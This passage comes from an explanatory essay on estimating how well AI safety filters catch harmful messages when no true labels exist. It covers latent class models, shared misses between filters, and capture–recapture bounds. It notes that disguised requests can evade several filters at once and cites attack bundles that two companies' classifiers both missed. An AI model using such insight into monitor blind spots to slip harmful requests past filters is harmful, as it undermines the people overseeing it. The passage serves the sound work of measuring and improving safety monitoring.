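In that example, nothing in the output looks wrong. If the filters' detection rates were instead 20 percentage points lower in the second population than in the first, the formulas would give C a false-alarm rate of −3.4%. A rate can't be negative, so the analyst would know that an assumption had failed.

Rydevik and colleagues use four populations to avoid assuming equal error rates for vaccinated and unvaccinated cattle. Each vaccination group has one population with high prevalence and one with low, which gives 12 observations for 12 unknowns. A filter operator could do the same with user and tool messages, if it could find high- and low-prevalence traffic within each role. One option is to compare accounts that have broken the rules before with ordinary accounts. But people who have already been caught may disguise their requests better,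 and then the error rates would differ between the two kinds of account.

### When filters miss the same messages

Filters often have similar training data, and some share an underlying language model, so they may miss the same attacks. In the case study by Singh and Srinivasa, classifiers from two companies both missed all 19 attack bundles. A latent class model would classify all 19 as harmless because no filter flagged them.

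A weaker overlap also distorts the estimates. Suppose C detects 80% of harmful messages and D detects 60%. If they were independent, both would catch 48% of harmful messages, but suppose both catch 54% because they tend to miss the same ones. The model would then estimate detection rates of 92% for C and 68% for D. It assumes that the filters agree only because both respond to whether a message is harmful, so any extra agreement raises its estimates of their accuracy.

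Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, checked this on three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true condition was known. They fitted the model without using the known conditions, then compared its results with them.

| Test | Detection rate: model | Detection rate: true | False-alarm rate: model | False-alarm rate: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 12.9% | 40.1% |
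| 2 | 76.2% | 62.5% | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 75.1% | 31.2% | 53.7% |

The model made all three tests look much better than they were. It estimated that people who passed all three had less than a 1% chance of having impaired hearing, but 23% of them had it. Nobody could have detected this error from the counts alone, because with only three tests the model uses all seven observations to estimate its seven unknowns, leaving none to check its fit.

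### Models that allow for shared misses

With more tests, analysts can add dependence to the model, for example by giving each case its own difficulty, which raises or lowers the detection rates of several tests together. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated this with five tests and 500 people, half of them infected. Four were similar blood tests, and the fifth was a bacterial culture that worked independently of them. In different scenarios, the blood tests depended on each other among infected people, among uninfected people, among both or not at all. Keddie and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets for each scenario and analyzed every data set with five models.

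Ignoring dependence caused the largest errors when the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people. These errors mainly affected the culture test. The model underestimated its true specificity of 99%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in only 8% of data sets. The estimated detection rates were nearly unbiased, but the intervals for the blood tests' detection rates were too narrow and contained the true value about 80% of the time.

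The culture test probably scored poorly because it disagreed with the majority. When it detected an infection that all four blood tests had missed, the model tended to count the result as a false alarm. Similarly, if an operator compares a filter built on a new principle with four conventional filters, the model may count the new filter's correct detections as false alarms when the others miss them.

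Allowing for dependence among infected people removed most of this error and reduced precision only slightly when there was no dependence. Keddie and colleagues therefore recommend allowing for it even when analysts are unsure whether it exists. The most general model, which allowed for dependence in both groups, was less stable and failed technical checks in 3% to 13% of data sets, depending on the scenario.

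The simulation didn't test whether fit statistics, which measure how closely a model reproduces the data, would expose a wrong model. A reanalysis of data from 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection, did compare fit. The model without any dependence fitted worst. Three models with different kinds of dependence predicted the data almost equally well, but gave detection rates of 60%, 67% and 74% for the culture test. The fit statistics helped rule out independence but couldn't show which of the three rates was right.

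Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, found in simulations that fit statistics often miss harmful dependence between tests at the sample sizes typical of medical studies. Filter operators have far more data, but with two filters and two populations, estimating the unknowns uses every degree of freedom, leaving none to test the fit. Four filters in one population would leave six. Even then, Pepe and Janes cite work showing that data usually can't distinguish one form of dependence from another. It is better to choose the form in advance from knowledge of how the tests work, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* suggests. For filters, that means finding out which ones share training data or an underlying model.

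### Early results on machine classifiers

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) applied the Hui–Walter model to machine-learning classifiers. In one experiment, two classifiers used 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The two populations were men and women. To make the classifiers independent, Slote and Lee trained them on different columns of the data.

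The model estimated detection rates of 61% and 79%, but the true rates were 45% and 52%. It also estimated both false-alarm rates at about 1%, when they were 6% and 9%. None of the four 95% intervals contained the true value. Some high earners may look like low earners in every column, and such shared misses would inflate the estimated detection rates. Error rates that differ between men and women could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

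The results were better on 369 breast tumors, where the intervals for all four error rates contained the true values. But when Slote and Lee fed in tumor data one case at a time, as in live use, the estimates were so unstable that they left out the first 250 steps. After that, many of the estimated error rates were still off by a factor of about two. They also warn that the method needs more work for rare classes, and harmful messages are rare in live traffic.

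An operator with only one judge might try to create several by asking the same language model repeatedly. Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested this in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, using 52,500 judgments from seven open models. The models decided whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged 250 human-labeled items ten times under each of three prompts.

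The repeated judgments were so similar that, on the 150 items split evenly between right and wrong answers, ten judgments carried as much information as one or two independent ones. A standard latent class model treats repeated judgments as independent and describes the number of "yes" votes with a binomial distribution. Zhang and Martinez replace the binomial with a beta-binomial distribution, which gives each item its own probability of a "yes" and adds one parameter, ρ, for the correlation between repeats.

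The binomial and beta-binomial models give very different results when a judge keeps missing the same item. Suppose a judge recognizes 70% of harmful messages and is asked about each message ten times. It would miss a harmful message all ten times about once in 170,000 cases if its answers were independent, but 19% of the time if they had a correlation of 0.8. Ten "no" votes are therefore near-proof that a message is harmless under a binomial model, but not under a beta-binomial model.

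The binomial model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and item set. None of its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the true value. The beta-binomial intervals contained it 90% of the time on the evenly split items, but they were on average 53 percentage points wide, which makes them of little use for choosing a filter.

The beta-binomial model did worse on a harder set of items, where its intervals contained the true rate in only 57% of cases. Most of the failures came from judge models that did not have the reference answer and did no better than chance. The analysis assumed that the judge was better than chance, so it could not represent these judges' true accuracy, which is the mirror solution problem.

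The model also needs at least five judgments per item to estimate ρ, and more judgments can't help if they always agree. In simulations with ten judgments per item, a correlation of 0.9 and a true total error rate of 25%, the model still underestimated the error rate by 19 percentage points. Zhang and Martinez studied repeated answers from one model at a time, so their results don't show how often different safety filters miss the same messages.

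### Detection or only agreement?

Critics of latent class models say the estimates describe how tests agree with each other, not how well they detect anything. Bertrand, Bénichou and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Hui and Walter's latent-class reference-free approach* that the method may be more useful for assessing agreement than diagnostic performance. Pepe and Janes went further in their working paper, writing that nobody can endorse the results as scientific while the assumptions remain untestable. In the version published two years later, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they asked instead for careful justification of the assumptions and a clear definition of the disease.

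*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade. A latent class model estimated that the first question missed 2% of those who had, but official records showed that it missed 26%. Graduates who concealed a bad grade probably did so in all three answers, so the model counted them as never having received one. A person who disguises a dangerous request may fool every filter in the same way.

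The hidden category may also differ from the one the operator cares about. Spencer discusses an analysis that used the verdicts of judges and juries in 411 burglary and car-theft trials as two "tests" of guilt. "Guilty" could mean that the defendant committed the crime or that the evidence proved it, and the model's results don't show which was measured. If two filters both react to violent words, the model's "harmful" class may consist largely of messages with such words, including news reports.

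The main argument for estimating detection from several imperfect filters together is that the usual alternative, treating the best filter as perfect and scoring the others against it, is worse. When Keddie and colleagues treated the culture test as perfect and scored the blood tests against it, they underestimated the blood tests' specificity by 10 to 20 points. Even a model that wrongly assumed the tests were independent did better.

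Both sides have a point, but the critics have stronger evidence from the cases where the truth was known. The estimates for the hearing tests, the graduates' answers and the census data all made the measurements look much more accurate than they were. A single estimated detection rate is therefore hard to defend, but it may still be useful as an upper limit. Spencer shows that a latent class model's error rates are too low, or at best correct, if the tests separate the model's two classes at least as well as chance and the results within each class don't depend on the truth. Under those conditions, if the estimated miss rate is 20%, the true miss rate is at least 20%, apart from sampling error.

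### Replacing one figure with a range

An analyst can also repeat the calculation under different assumptions about shared misses. In the rows below, the correlation between C's and D's results on harmful messages varies, while their false alarms stay independent. Every row fits the 20,000 messages in the example exactly.

| Assumed correlation on harmful messages | C's detection rate | D's detection rate | Prevalence in the two populations |
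|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60% | 5% and 20% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 57% | 5.3% and 21% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 53% | 5.8% and 23% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 47% | 6.7% and 27% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 38% | 9.1% and 36% |

The operator could estimate a plausible correlation from a labeled test. In the invented test, for example, the correlation between configurations A and B was 0.18 on the 300 harmful user messages. Live traffic may contain disguises that the testers never tried and neither filter recognizes, so the range of assumed correlations should extend well above 0.18.

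Capture–recapture allows the same treatment and also gives a firm upper limit. C and D caught 460 confirmed harmful messages between them, so C's detection rate can't exceed 400/460, or 87%, however the filters depend on each other. To estimate the rate itself, the analyst assumes an odds ratio, which compares C's odds of catching a message that D caught with its odds of catching one that D missed. An odds ratio of 1 means the filters are independent and gives the original estimate of 40 messages missed by both. That number is proportional to the odds ratio, so a ratio of 5 gives 200 missed messages and lowers C's estimated detection rate to 61%. A ratio of 10 gives 400 and lowers the rate to 47%.

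People can narrow these ranges considerably by labeling a small sample of the messages that neither filter flagged. The first population has 8,419 such messages. A random sample of 300 would contain, on average, one or two harmful messages if the filters were independent and about 14 if the correlation were 0.4.
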